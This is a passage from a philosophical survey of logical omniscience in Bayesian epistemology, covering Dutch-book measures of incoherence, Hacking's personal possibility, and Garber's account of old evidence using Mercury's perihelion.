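The choice of divisor can also change which of two people is more incoherent. Suppose a second bettor prices the same states at 0.7, 0.75 and 0. Her highest rates are about 0.31 for loss, 0.82 for profit and 0.23 for the neutral rate, compared with about 0.33, 0.67 and 0.20 for the first bettor. The first bettor is more incoherent by the rate of loss, but the second is more incoherent by the other two measures.

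The Dutch book argument doesn't determine which divisor is right, because it only distinguishes a sure loss of zero from a larger one. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares measures based on Dutch books with measures of distance from the nearest coherent credences, and argues that one measure of each type is best for measuring a person's overall incoherence. Researchers have since applied both types to language models' forecasts.

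### Pricing new bets from incoherent credences

Someone who knows that her prices are incoherent may have to price a new bet before she can fix them. Seidenfeld and his colleagues offer her a rule they call pseudo-expectation. She multiplies what the new bet pays in each state by her existing price for that state and adds up the results. This is the usual expected value formula, applied to prices that are not probabilities.

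The bettor with prices 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 might be offered a new bet that pays 1 dollar in the first state, nothing in the second and 50 cents in the third. Her pseudo-expectation for it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65. A bookie who sells her this bet for 65 cents gains no new advantage, because the bookie could already sell her the same payoffs separately, at her old prices, for the same total. Since her prices for the states add up to more than 1, she can price any number of bets this way without raising her rate of loss above 1/3, provided each bet pays nothing in at least one state.

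A careless price can raise her rate of loss. Suppose she prices a 1-dollar bet on "the first state or the second" at 50 cents. A bookie sells her the two separate bets for $1.40 and buys the combined bet from her for 50 cents. The payoffs cancel in every state, so she loses 90 cents. She risked $1.40 on the bets she bought and 50 cents on the one she sold, so her rate of loss is 0.9/1.9, or nearly half.

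Under the rule, she should have priced the combined bet at $1.40. That price is absurd for a bet that pays at most $1, but her earlier prices already commit her to paying that much for the two parts. The rule keeps her prices from becoming more incoherent but does not correct the incoherence already in them.

### Random points in a circle

A bettor must learn more mathematics to become less incoherent about it. Seidenfeld and his colleagues describe a way to do this with ordinary statistics. A square inscribed in a circle of radius 1 has a diagonal of 2 and therefore an area of 2, while the circle has an area of π. A point chosen at random inside the circle therefore falls inside the square with probability 2/π. Someone who does not know the value of 2/π can estimate it by generating many random points and counting how many land in the square.

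Suppose she divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and gives credence 0.1 to each, spread evenly within it. Her credences add up to 1 and look like a reasonable prior, but they are incoherent because arithmetic shows that 2/π is about 0.637, which rules out nine of the ten intervals. She still calculates as though all ten were possible. Her price for a bet that the next point falls in the square is a pseudo-expectation, the average of the candidate values for the chance, weighted by her credence in each. She can price sequences of points in the same way, and use those prices to revise her credences by Bayes's theorem.

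If 64 of the first 100 points land in the square, her credence in the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 rises from 0.1 to about 0.7. If 637 of the first 1,000 land there, her credence exceeds 0.99. With probability 1, her credences concentrate around the true value and her incoherence shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows.

That last claim depends on how one measures incoherence. It is right by the neutral rate. The best a bookie can do against her is to buy a bet on the true interval, which costs her 1 minus her credence in that interval for every dollar of stakes, so her neutral rate falls from 0.9 to about 0.3 and then below 0.01. But her rate of loss is still 1 after a million points, as it was at the start. As long as she has any credence in a false interval, a bookie can sell her a bet on it, and she will lose everything she pays. The rate of loss is therefore useless for measuring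 progress when the uncertainty is about mathematics.

Good had suggested another way to do this calculation that would keep the statistician coherent throughout. He imagined an entirely trustworthy assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who generates the points and tells her only that some event with a fixed unknown chance has occurred 64 times in 100. He does not tell her that the chance is 2/π, so she can spread her credence over the numbers between 0 and 1 and update it without breaking any axiom.

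Seidenfeld and his colleagues reject this device because it works only while the statistician does not know what she is estimating, and she wanted to estimate 2/π. If the assistant never tells her, she learns about an unnamed quantity and nothing about π. If he does tell her, the axioms require her to be certain of its exact value, so her carefully calculated credences immediately become incoherent. The device also requires her to go without a relevant fact that the assistant could simply tell her, which is hard to reconcile with Good's own 1967 theorem that free information is never worth refusing. Seidenfeld and his colleagues would rather let her know what she is estimating and admit that she is incoherent. They also object to Daniel Garber's proposal to treat logical relations as unanalysed sentences.

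### Whether less incoherence is better

An ideal that people can't reach can still matter to them if getting closer to it brings benefits. In papers published in 2017 and 2018, Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel asked whether getting closer to coherence does. They considered two benefits, a smaller sure loss to a bookie and greater accuracy, which means credences closer to the truth. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. James Joyce had shown in 1998 that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are certain to be more accurate.

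De Bona and Staffel proved that a bettor can become more accurate and less exposed to sure loss at the same time if she moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek gives the example of Joshua, who has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and also 0.2 that it will not. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Joshua's Brier score, which measures inaccuracy, starts at 0.68 however the coin lands. It drops to 0.6682 if he raises both credences to 0.21, and to 0.5 if he raises them to 0.5. His neutral rate, which measures his exposure to sure loss, falls steadily from 0.3 to 0 over the same path. Joshua therefore benefits from moving towards coherence even if he never reaches it, which is what a defender of an unreachable ideal needs.

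The theorem covers only moves in that direction. Suppose Joshua changes his credences to 0.9 for heads and 0.2 for not-heads. They now add up to 1.1 instead of 0.4, so he is much closer to coherence. But if the coin lands tails, his Brier score more than doubles, to 1.45, which leaves him worse off. De Bona and Staffel do not claim that becoming less incoherent always makes a reasoner better off.

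Joshua has still improved in one sense. The squared distance from his first credences to the nearest coherent ones is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. This equals the accuracy he was certain to gain by moving there, since 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. For any measure built this way, a person's distance from coherence equals the most accuracy she could be certain to gain. With credences of 0.9 and 0.2, Joshua is giving up a certain gain of only 0.005. It is arguably better to give up less, just as an option certain to cost 90 dollars more than an alternative seems a worse choice than one certain to cost 1 dollar more. It takes a further argument to show that giving up less makes his credences better overall, because a person can give up very little certain gain and still be badly wrong.

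Konek finds a different weakness, which is that someone can become harder to exploit but worse at choosing. Suppose Joshua knows the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.2. He has to choose between option F, which pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if not, and option G, which costs him 1 if it lands heads and pays 6 if not. G is the better choice whenever the chance of heads is below 1/3. At 0.2, G is worth 4.6 on average and F only 3.8. If he consults his credence of 0.2 in heads, he will correctly choose G. As he becomes less exploitable by moving his credences in heads and not-heads towards 0.5 each, his credence in heads passes 1/3 and he switches to F. Consulting his credence in not-heads wouldn't lead him to G either, because that credence would have to exceed 2/3 and it stops at 0.5.

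He ought to move towards 0.2 and 0.8, which fits what he knows about the coin and reduces his sure loss just as fast. Konek concludes that immunity to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action, since a conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster can both be perfectly immune. He proposes to keep the general strategy but to measure practical value by how well credences do across many decisions. He shows that if this measure and the measure of accuracy are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence is certain to improve both. Staffel says that her theory evaluates people's credences and is not meant to tell them how to revise them.

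In Joshua's case, anyone can see which credences are coherent, because a coin either lands heads or does not. For a digit of pi, however, only certainty in the true digit is coherent, so distance from coherence is distance from the truth. De Bona and Staffel's recommendation then requires the bettor to move her credences towards the right digit, which she could do only if she already knew that digit.

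The measures do help with the puzzle of the guesser, who picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it, and so has a chance of being coherent, unlike the bettor who gives 1/10 to each digit. By the neutral rate, the even spread scores 0.9, and the guesser, who scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, also averages 0.9. By the Brier score, the even spread scores 0.9 whatever the digit is, while the guesser scores 0 one time in ten and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.8. A squared distance therefore favours the more sensible bettor. However, the average uses a chance of 1/10 that the guess is right, and on every measure a lucky guesser still gets the same perfect score as someone who did the calculation.

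Christensen defends coherence as an ideal, but he has come to doubt that moving closer to it always makes someone's beliefs more rational. Suppose he proves a theorem T, checks the proof several times and becomes certain of T, as coherence requires. A trusted colleague then tells him that someone has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99 per cent of those who take it, and its only noticeable symptom is sweaty palms. His palms are sweaty. It would surely be irrational for him to remain certain of T, even if he is in the unaffected 1 per cent and his proof is perfect. Lowering his credence to 0.5 moves him away from the ideal on every measure of incoherence, but his evidence calls for it. He could stay coherent without effort by remaining certain of T, so human limitations are not the obstacle.

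The same problem affects credences in ordinary matters of fact. If a claim P entails Q, coherence requires the same credence in P as in "P and Q". But someone with good reason to doubt his own proof of the entailment should perhaps be slightly more confident of P than of "P and Q". He would then be incoherent, even though neither claim is a truth of logic.

On Smithies's theory, T is justified because it is a logical truth, and evidence that the coffee was drugged cannot defeat that justification. The evidence can stop a person from making proper use of the justification, so Christensen meets the ordinary standard if he doubts T, though certainty remains the ideal. This preserves the claim that coherence is the ideal. It also implies that someone with strong reason to think he was drugged has conclusive justification for believing that his proof is correct, and so for believing that he was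 lucky.

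## Hacking's view: a book counts only if the bookie knows no more than the bettor

A bettor who gives credence 1/10 to each possible value of a remote digit of pi can lose for certain only to a bookie who has worked out the digit. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), his reply to Savage, Hacking took such a loss to show only that the bookie knew more than she did, whereas defenders of the omniscient ideal take it to show a fault in her credences. He kept the Dutch book argument but counted a sure loss against the bettor only if the bookie knew no more than she did.

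### Bets on what people can find out

In the usual version of the argument, a bet on a sentence pays if the sentence is true. In Hacking's version, it pays only when somebody finds out that the sentence is true. The difference hardly matters for a horse race. But a bettor who has sold a bet on the correct value of a remote digit of pi doesn't have to pay until somebody computes the digit. If she has sold a bet on a conjecture that nobody ever proves, she never has to pay. Her "certain" loss therefore depends on what somebody knows or will come to know.

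Awkwardly, this means that someone who buys a bet on a conjecture and another on its negation may never collect on either. So she might sensibly pay less than a dollar for the pair, even though she knows that either the conjecture or its negation is true. The argument works best for questions that somebody will settle.

Hacking also attaches credences to sentences of a personal language, meaning sentences as the bettor herself uses them. Philosophers often attach credences to propositions instead, and many treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Equivalent sentences then express the same proposition, so nobody could give them different credences. If credences attach to sentences, a bettor can be more confident that a number is a multiple of 9 than that its digits add up to a multiple of 9. A drawback is that creatures without language seem to have credences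 too. Pettigrew, who rebuilt Hacking's view in 2020, treats sentences as a convenient stand-in for whatever credences are really about.

### Personal possibility

A sentence is *personally possible* for someone if she does not know it to be false. The standard therefore depends on what counts as knowing. Hacking uses "know" as an examiner would, giving no marks to a candidate who could have derived the answer from things she knew but did not.

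Knowledge in this sense is not closed even under modus ponens, the inference from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A bettor may know that the digits of a serial number add up to 36, and that if they do, the number is a multiple of 9. Until she puts the two together, she does not know that the number is a multiple of 9, and it remains personally possible for her that it is not.

Hacking describes a scale of possibility with six steps, each of which excludes more than the one before. Personal possibility is the most permissive, and the scale continues past logical possibility. If we judged the bettor by everything that follows from her knowledge by modus ponens, we would rule out the possibility that the serial number is not a multiple of 9. If we judged her by every proof, however long, we would also rule out all but one of the ten values for the digit of pi.

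The second step comes from a proposal by Vickers (1965) in *Some Remarks on Coherence and Subjective Probability*. It requires somewhat more logic than personal possibility and much less than logical possibility. Vickers defended reading probability theory as a logic of partial belief, partly because this reading makes clear what it means for partial beliefs to be consistent. Decades later, in *Logic, Probability, and Coherence*, Vickers still thought that anyone who treats probability as prudent partial belief would struggle to explain how deductive logic constrains it, because that approach presumes logical omniscience.

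### The revised axioms and the revised argument

Credences still have to lie between 0 and 1. The other two axioms of probability now refer to what is personally possible:

- Certainty: if it is not personally possible for a sentence to be false, its credence is 1.
- Additivity: if it is not personally possible for two sentences to be true together, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

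In the second axiom, the bettor also has to recognise that the third sentence is the disjunction of the first two. As Pettigrew puts it, the ordinary rules of probability come to apply to her as she learns which sentences are logical truths, disjunctions and conjunctions.

To support the weaker axioms, Hacking needs to argue that a certain loss is not always evidence of incoherence. In his example, a bettor has credence 1/2 that a coin will land heads, and a bookie who knows that both sides are heads pays her 50 cents for a $1 bet on heads. The bookie is certain to win 50 cents, but the bettor is not incoherent, because her price was reasonable for someone who had not seen both sides of the coin.

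On Hacking's definition, a bettor is incoherent if someone who knows no more than she does could be sure of winning from her. The bookie with the trick coin and the bookie who has computed the digit of pi both know more than the bettor, so their sure wins don't make her incoherent. She is incoherent if she knows that two horses cannot both win and still prices "one or the other wins" below the sum of her prices for each. A bookie can then find the winning bets by comparing her prices, without knowing anything about the horses that she doesn't.

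By the revised theorem, a bettor violates the revised axioms if and only if someone who knows no more than she does could be sure of winning from her. A version of the theorem holds at every step of the scale, because the weighted-average result applies to any set of valuations that a notion of possibility allows.

Pettigrew illustrates this with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". A bettor who has not noticed how they are related treats all eight combinations of truth values as possible. Any three credences between 0 and 1 are then coherent, including 0.5 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.3 in C.

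Now she notices that C is "A or B". That excludes four of the eight valuations, so her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. Her old prices are now incoherent. Someone who knows only what she knows can sell her a $1 bet on A for 50 cents and buy a $1 bet on C from her for 30 cents. Whenever her bet on A wins, she owes a dollar on C, so she loses at least 20 cents.

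She might repair this by raising her credence in C to 0.7. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, only three valuations remain, and her credence in C must rise to 0.9.

Pettigrew points out that the accuracy argument generalises in the same way. For any set of admitted valuations, the credences open to a sure loss are also those for which some alternative is certain to be more accurate. So switching from money to accuracy does not settle which valuations to admit.

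### How learning logic changes credences

On this view, calculating, like observing, excludes cases that were possible for the bettor. But the view does not always settle what her new credences should be. Suppose she has credence 0.5 in each of A, B and C when she notices that C is "A or B". The usual rule for learning is to drop the excluded valuations and scale up the weights of the others until they add to 1, but her three credences do not determine those weights. If she had put half her weight on "all true" and half on "all false", her credences would stay the same. If she had spread it evenly over the eight valuations, her credence in C would rise to 0.75.

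She could avoid the problem if she already had a credence in the sentence "C is the disjunction of A and B", since she could then treat her discovery as learning that sentence. Pettigrew argues that this cannot cover every case, because to use the sentence she has to understand how its truth depends on its parts. If she lacks that understanding, adding another sentence to explain it raises the same problem.

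### Comparing two products

Hacking's example concerns a man comparing two products of five-digit binary numbers. He gives credence 0.4 to the first product being larger, 0.4 to the second being larger and 0.2 to their being equal. For illustration, let the products be 10111 × 10101 and 11010 × 10010. In decimal, these are 23 × 21 = 483 and 26 × 18 = 468, so the first is larger.

The classical axioms require credences of 1, 0 and 0. A bookie who has multiplied the numbers can buy a $1 bet on the first product from the man for 40 cents, and the man will lose 60 cents. The revised axioms allow his credences, at least until he does the multiplication himself, because all three answers are personally possible for him, he knows that exactly one is right, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 1.

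The revised axioms still forbid a good deal:

- If he raises his credence in "equal" to 0.3, his credences add up to 1.1. Someone who has multiplied nothing can sell him all three bets for $1.10, and he will get back exactly $1.
- If he understands that "the products differ" means that one or the other is larger, he must give it credence 0.8. At 0.7, an opponent could sell him the two separate bets for 80 cents, buy the combined bet for 70 cents, and keep the difference.
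- If he notices the last digits, he can no longer give "equal" any credence. The first product multiplies two numbers ending in 1, so it ends in 1, while the second ends in 0.

In the last case the examiner's sense of knowledge matters. The man may know the rule for last digits and see all four numbers without having applied the rule. Until he applies it, his credence of 0.2 in "equal" is coherent.

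The axioms also permit some credences that look unreasonable. The man could pick an answer at random and become certain of it. Certainty in any one answer is a weighted average with all the weight on one valuation, so a bookie who knows no more than he does cannot be sure of beating him. On Hacking's view he is therefore coherent, as is the bettor who spreads her credence evenly over the digits of pi.

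A stronger condition, strict coherence, would exclude the guesser. Hacking (1968), in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence*, quotes Abner Shimony's definition, which counts a person as strictly incoherent if he is open even to a weak Dutch book. Someone who becomes certain by guessing will pay a full dollar for a $1 bet on his answer. He cannot gain, and as far as he knows he might lose the dollar. Applied to personally possible cases, strict coherence forbids certainty in anything a person does not know.

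### Whether the axioms are too weak

One objection is that these axioms excuse any lapse in logic, since a bettor who misses a consequence can always say she did not know it. Sinan Dogramaci, whose objection Pettigrew discusses, worries that the requirement of certainty becomes empty, because for any sentence, there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false.

Pettigrew accepts that there is no sentence of which everyone must be certain, but replies that it doesn't follow that nobody must be certain of anything. For example, he has taught logic many times and has repeatedly proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he is required to be certain of it. He could still break this requirement if something interfered with the usual effect of a proof on his confidence and left him with a credence of 0.5.

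The reply suits his version of the view better than Hacking's. For Hacking, what matters is whether the person *knows* the sentence. Somebody with credence 0.5 in a theorem arguably doesn't know it, even if he has proved it, so its falsity is still personally possible for him and he breaks no rule. If so, the certainty axiom constrains him very little. Additivity constrains him more, because it governs how credences fit together. A gambler who is 90 per cent confident of each horse in a three-horse race may know that only one can win, in which case his credences violate additivity.

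Hacking's definition also lets us criticise a lapse in logic without calling it incoherence. A man who bets heavily on the product of two numbers when he could have worked it out in a minute may be careless, and so may a woman who bets on a coin without turning it over. Both can be criticised for not gathering useful information that was easy to get.

Another objection is that a theorem which holds for every notion of possibility on the scale gives us no reason to choose one over another. This is correct, and it counts equally against the classical argument, whose theorem is just the version for logical possibility. The choice needs some other reason, and Hacking offers one. On his account, being open to a Dutch book is a fault because the bettor loses to someone who knows no more than the bettor does.

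Pettigrew defends the same choice by first rejecting stricter standards. If only the actual world counted, anyone who chose an option that turned out worse than another would be irrational, and nobody accepts that. Counting only the metaphysically possible cases is still too strict, because a rational person can doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. He explains both verdicts by taking rationality to be doing one's best as judged from one's own limited perspective, and some logically impossible cases are open from that perspective too. Someone like Smithies can accept both verdicts but refuse to count logically impossible cases, on the ground that logic, unlike astronomy, is part of what makes a perspective rational.

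### How much the opponent may work out

It is harder to say what an opponent who "knows no more" may do with what he knows. Suppose the logic student meets Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), and understands how each of its three conditionals, p → q, (p → q) → p and the whole formula, depends on its parts. Together with p and q, the conditionals make five sentences and 32 conceivable valuations. Only four valuations respect all three conditionals, and the law is true in all four. The weighted-average rule therefore requires her to be certain of the law before she has filled in a single row of the truth table, but Pettigrew introduced her as someone who may reasonably be unsure at that point. He can reply that she has not yet applied her general understanding to these formulas, but that will not help if she has considered each conditional separately but not all three together.

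Hacking's version does better here, because the student does not yet know the law, and an opponent who worked it out would know more than she does. But an opponent who could make no inferences would never be sure of winning, since even the simplest book against additivity combines a known incompatibility with a sum over three prices. The view must therefore allow the opponent some reasoning but limit how much. One possibility is to allow only the short books that correspond directly to the two axioms, each of which takes one or two known facts and a little arithmetic. Without such a limit, a bettor who knows how sixty atomic sentences combine in a list of long formulas faces the same intractable check of her credences as before.

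Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, rejects the approach for two other reasons. He objects that if coherence depends on what a person knows of logic, a theory of belief keeps little of the mathematical structure it needs. He also objects that the theory must then use the notion of knowledge, which is philosophically troublesome and which it had not needed before.

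The complaint about structure has considerable merit. In ordinary probability theory, the credence in A always equals the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B", and much of the calculation with evidence depends on splits like this. On Hacking's view, the equation applies to a bettor only if she has recognised that the two cases exclude each other and together make up A, so a theorist must find out what she has noticed before using it. In small problems, such as inferring the bias of a coin from twenty tosses, she can see all the connections and the whole theory applies, but the theory loses more of its structure in problems where people know less of the logic.

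Pettigrew tries to answer the complaint about knowledge by defining personal possibility without it. On his definition, a case is personally possible for someone if they have not ruled it out by observation, reasoning or some other mental activity. But on one reading of "ruled out" that he suggests, the activity must be reliable, and many philosophers think reliability is what turns a true belief into knowledge, so part of the difficulty may remain.

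Despite these objections, Garber describes his solution as very much in the spirit of Hacking's. Like Hacking, he allows cases that logic rules out, but he keeps the probability axioms at full strength and chooses the cases according to the sentences under investigation rather than what the person knows.

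## Garber's view: logical relations as unanalysed sentences

Garber came to the problem of logical omniscience from the philosophy of science. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that theories often gain support from facts known long before the theories were proposed, and that the Bayesian account of evidence seems to rule this out. Garber traced the trouble to logical omniscience. If he is right, requiring logical omniscience distorts the Bayesian account of ordinary scientific learning as well as of mathematics.

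### Evidence that was already known

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, shifts a little with every revolution. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that it shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. According to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, the observed excess is 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity predicts 43. Physicists have since treated the orbit as powerful evidence for general relativity.

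Bayesians usually say that evidence e confirms a theory h for a person if her credence in h given e is higher than her credence in h. By Bayes's theorem, her credence in h given e equals her credence in h multiplied by the ratio of her credence in e given h to her credence in e. By 1915 everyone concerned was certain of the facts about Mercury's orbit, so both credences in that ratio were 1 and those facts could not raise anyone's credence in general relativity.

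Garber separates two puzzles. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for general relativity, although it no longer makes any physicist more confident in the theory. He assumes we can explain this by asking what physicists would have thought if they had not known about the orbit. The second is how a fact Einstein already knew could raise his confidence in 1915. Hypothetical credences cannot explain this, because his confidence actually rose.

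On Garber's diagnosis, Einstein did not know that his theory entailed the advance of Mercury's perihelion. If he had built the theory to yield 43 seconds of arc, he would have learned nothing new from the calculation, and nobody would expect it to impress him. A logically omniscient reasoner is always in that position, because she knows all the consequences of a theory as soon as she considers it. Many Bayesians had accepted omniscience as a harmless idealisation in a theory of learning from experience. Garber concludes that even such a theory needs an account of how people learn logical truths.

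### Two ways to learn a logical fact

Good had suggested what Garber calls the *evolving probability* model. When a reasoner discovers that h entails e, she sets her credence in e given h to 1 and adjusts her other credences until they are as coherent as she can make them. This makes coherence a goal for the end of inquiry, and until then her credences need not satisfy the theorems of probability. Garber was willing to accept this, but he found worse problems with the model.

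The model does not determine her new credences. Suppose she has credence 0.4 in h and 0.3 in "h and e". The entailment requires these to be equal, and she can make them equal by lowering h to 0.3, by raising "h and e" to 0.4, or by moving both to 0.5. Her confidence in the theory may therefore fall, stay the same or rise. The model also uses a different rule for logical learning than for empirical learning, a difference Garber wanted to remove. It also fails in the cases that prompted the inquiry, where she is already certain of e. Her credence in e given h is then already 1, so discovering the entailment changes nothing.

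The alternative is conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for evidence. The reasoner has a credence in the sentence "h entails e" before she knows whether it is true. When she learns that it is, her new credence in any claim is her old credence in that claim given "h entails e". This rule determines every new credence and treats logical and empirical discoveries alike. But the Dutch book argument seems to require credence 1 in a true entailment from the start, and conditionalizing on something already certain has no effect.

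### A language for one problem

Whether a bettor faces a Dutch book depends on which cases count as possible, and Garber thinks which cases count depends on what the Bayesian theory is for. *Global Bayesianism* tries to describe a scientific robot that reasons in one language capable of expressing every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. Only logically possible cases count for this robot, so it has to be logically omniscient. Garber doubts that such a language exists and points out that working statisticians do not use one. He prefers *local Bayesianism*, which treats the theory as a hand-held calculator into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to her problem.

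For the problem of Mercury, she might enter three sentences into the calculator: h, e and "h entails e", written h ⊢ e. The calculator treats each as atomic, that is, as having no internal structure. The three sentences can be true or false in eight combinations. Coherence requires certainty in compounds that are true in all eight, such as "h or not h", but permits any credence in h ⊢ e. If h does entail e, she will lose any bet she makes against h ⊢ e, but this is not a Dutch book by Garber's definition, because h ⊢ e is false in some of the eight combinations.

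So far, nothing in the account makes h ⊢ e mean that h entails e. Garber therefore adds a constraint based on modus ponens. The credence in "A, and A ⊢ B" must equal the credence in "A, and B, and A ⊢ B". This gives zero credence to the case in which A and A ⊢ B are true and B is false, and still allows the other seven combinations of truth values for the three sentences.

The bettor described earlier has credence 0.6 that a banknote's serial number is a multiple of 9 (A) and credence 0.5 that its digits add up to a multiple of 3 (B). She must therefore give at least 0.1 to "A and not B". The constraint makes A ⊢ B false in that case, so her credence in A ⊢ B can be at most 0.9. If it were 0.95, a bookie could sell her $1 bets on A and on A ⊢ B for a total of $1.55 and buy a $1 bet on B from her for 50 cents. She would have paid a net $1.05 and would get back at most $1 in each of the seven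 cases the constraint allows, so she would lose at least 5 cents. On Garber's view, unlike the classical one, she is incoherent only if she is more than 90 per cent sure of the entailment.

Garber proved that an agent can satisfy the modus ponens constraint and still doubt entailments. He considered a language with infinitely many atomic sentences and an entailment sentence for every pair of their compounds. In this language, some assignment of credences obeys the probability axioms and the constraint while giving every entailment sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The only exceptions are sentences of the form "a tautology entails a contradiction", which must have credence 0.

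For an ordinary sentence A, the proof gives A ⊢ B the same credences as "not A", both alone and in every combination with other sentences. The conjunction of A and A ⊢ B then has credence zero, so the modus ponens constraint is trivially satisfied. This establishes consistency, but a reasoner with these credences would become certain that a theory was false as soon as she learned that it entailed anything. Garber needed another theorem to show that learning an entailment can support a theory.

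### From 0.4 to 0.75

The further theorem starts from any two credences strictly between 0 and 1, one for the theory and one for the entailment. Unless h and e are already logically connected in certain ways within the language, there are infinitely many ways of filling in the other credences so that e is certain, the modus ponens constraint holds, and learning h ⊢ e raises the credence in h. Garber's example gives h and h ⊢ e credence 0.4 each:

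| | h ⊢ e is true | h ⊢ e is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the scientist completes the derivation, she drops the column in which h ⊢ e is false and scales up the other so that it adds to 1. Her credence in h becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If she had instead discovered that h does not entail e, her credence in h would have fallen to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

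The rise depends on the numbers inside the table. If she had thought the theory's truth had no bearing on the entailment, the top left entry would have been 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and learning the entailment would have left her credence in h at 0.4. If that entry had been 0.06, with the others adjusted to keep the same totals, her credence would have dropped to 0.15. In general, learning h ⊢ e raises her credence in h exactly when she thinks the entailment is more likely if h is true than if h is false. In the example, these likelihoods are 3/4 and 1/6. The theorem proves that old evidence can support a theory in this way, but it doesn't give the conditions under which it should.

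### What the reasoner must still know

Garber's reasoner still has to be certain of every tautology in the enlarged language, however long. Oddly, if A entails B by truth tables alone, she must be certain that "if A then B" is true but may doubt A ⊢ B. Garber replies that she can be sure a sentence is true without being sure that it is valid. Anyone who finds this uncomfortable can add a rule requiring certainty in A ⊢ B whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of the original language. He thinks little would be lost, because most entailments that scientists discover depend on richer mathematics than truth tables.

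A slightly stronger rule, requiring certainty in A ⊢ B whenever the reasoner is certain of "if A then B", would bring back the original problem. Anyone certain of e is certain of "if h then e", so she would have to be certain of h ⊢ e before doing any derivation.

Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, objects that Garber excuses the wrong kind of ignorance. "Everything that is F is F" is atomic in a truth-functional language, so the reasoner may give it any credence, yet she must recognise a tautology several pages long. Eells also considers a theory and a piece of evidence that the language treats as atomic but that have a hidden truth-functional structure. Two other sentences in the language may have the same structure explicitly. The reasoner must then see that one of these follows from the other, but Garber lets her miss the identical connection between theory and evidence. Howson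 calls this "selective blindness".

Garber can answer that the calculator is meant to hold only a few sentences. Three atomic sentences give a truth table with eight rows, so the tautologies are easy to check. But then what a person may be ignorant of depends on which sentences somebody chose to enter, and checking truth tables becomes intractable again when the problem is large enough. Eells would prefer a theory on which whether a person must know a logical truth depends on how complex it is, or one on which rationality comes in degrees, though he leaves the measure of complexity for others to develop.

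### Whether the new sentence means "entails"

Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, argues that the modus ponens constraint is too weak to give h ⊢ e its intended meaning. The constraint would still hold if A ⊢ B meant "A and B". He imagines an old-fashioned Bayesian who insists that a scientist whose confidence rises must have conditionalized on something, and who calls that unknown something "h ⊢ e". This Bayesian could also prove Garber's theorems, but would have explained nothing.

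Van Fraassen therefore asks what would happen if Garber added conditional proof, the rule that A implies B if one can derive B after assuming A. A version for credences would require certainty in A ⊢ B if "A and not B" has zero credence in every state of opinion in some relevant class. Suppose the class contains the states a person could reach from her present one by learning more. Conditionalizing never raises a credence from zero, so if she is certain of e, "h and not e" has zero credence in all of these states, and she must be certain of h ⊢ e. He proves that h ⊢ e would then always have the same credence as the ordinary "if h then e".

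The class could instead include the opinions she might have had if she had never learned e. Van Fraassen doubts that anyone can say what those opinions would have been. Physicists could have been unaware of Mercury's orbit only if the history of science had gone differently, and nobody knows how those physicists would have received Einstein's theory.

Van Fraassen reports that Garber did not seem impressed by the argument, and Garber's paper suggests why. Garber lists several natural properties of entailment that modus ponens does not guarantee, for example that A entails C if A entails B and B entails C, and warns that each added constraint brings the reasoner closer to omniscience. The rule of conditional proof in van Fraassen's version is also a strange demand on a bounded reasoner, because it treats her observation of e as a derivation of e from h. But van Fraassen is right that one constraint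 does not fix what h ⊢ e means. Garber relies on the scientist's understanding of the sentence outside the calculator to supply the rest of its meaning.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane raise a related doubt with the example of a statistician who generates random points in a circle and does not know the value of 2/π. In Garber's calculator, "2/π lies between 0.6 and 0.7" would be an atomic sentence with no more connection to π than a sentence about some unnamed quantity. They question whether a credence in that sentence matches what the statistician is unsure about. On Garber's view, the statistician uses the sentence's meaning when she chooses her initial credences and when she decides whether it is true. But his theory does not describe these steps, which are where her mathematical knowledge matters.

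### Whether the orbit or the calculation confirmed the theory

Glymour accepted part of Garber's solution, which Garber had shown him before publication. He agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. But he thought the interesting task was to describe that connection, and that degrees of belief were "at best, epiphenomenal".

On Garber's account, Mercury's orbit did not itself raise anyone's confidence in general relativity; the calculation deriving the orbit from the theory did. Howson objects that Einstein wrote that the orbit confirmed his theory, and physicists have agreed with him. Howson grants that the calculation caused the increase in confidence, but he denies that a cause of belief is always a confirmation of it, since a drug could also make someone believe in general relativity. He also finds it bizarre that a theory in physics should be confirmed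 by a purely mathematical fact, which is what an entailment is, since a statement that one sentence entails another can be coded as a statement about whole numbers.

The idea seems less bizarre in an everyday case. A detective knows how far a suspect had to drive and how fast his car can go. She later divides the distance by the speed, finds that he could have reached the house in time, and reasonably becomes more confident that he is guilty. Everything she learned about the suspect followed from facts she already had. Unlike a drug that changed her confidence, the calculation bears on whether he did it.

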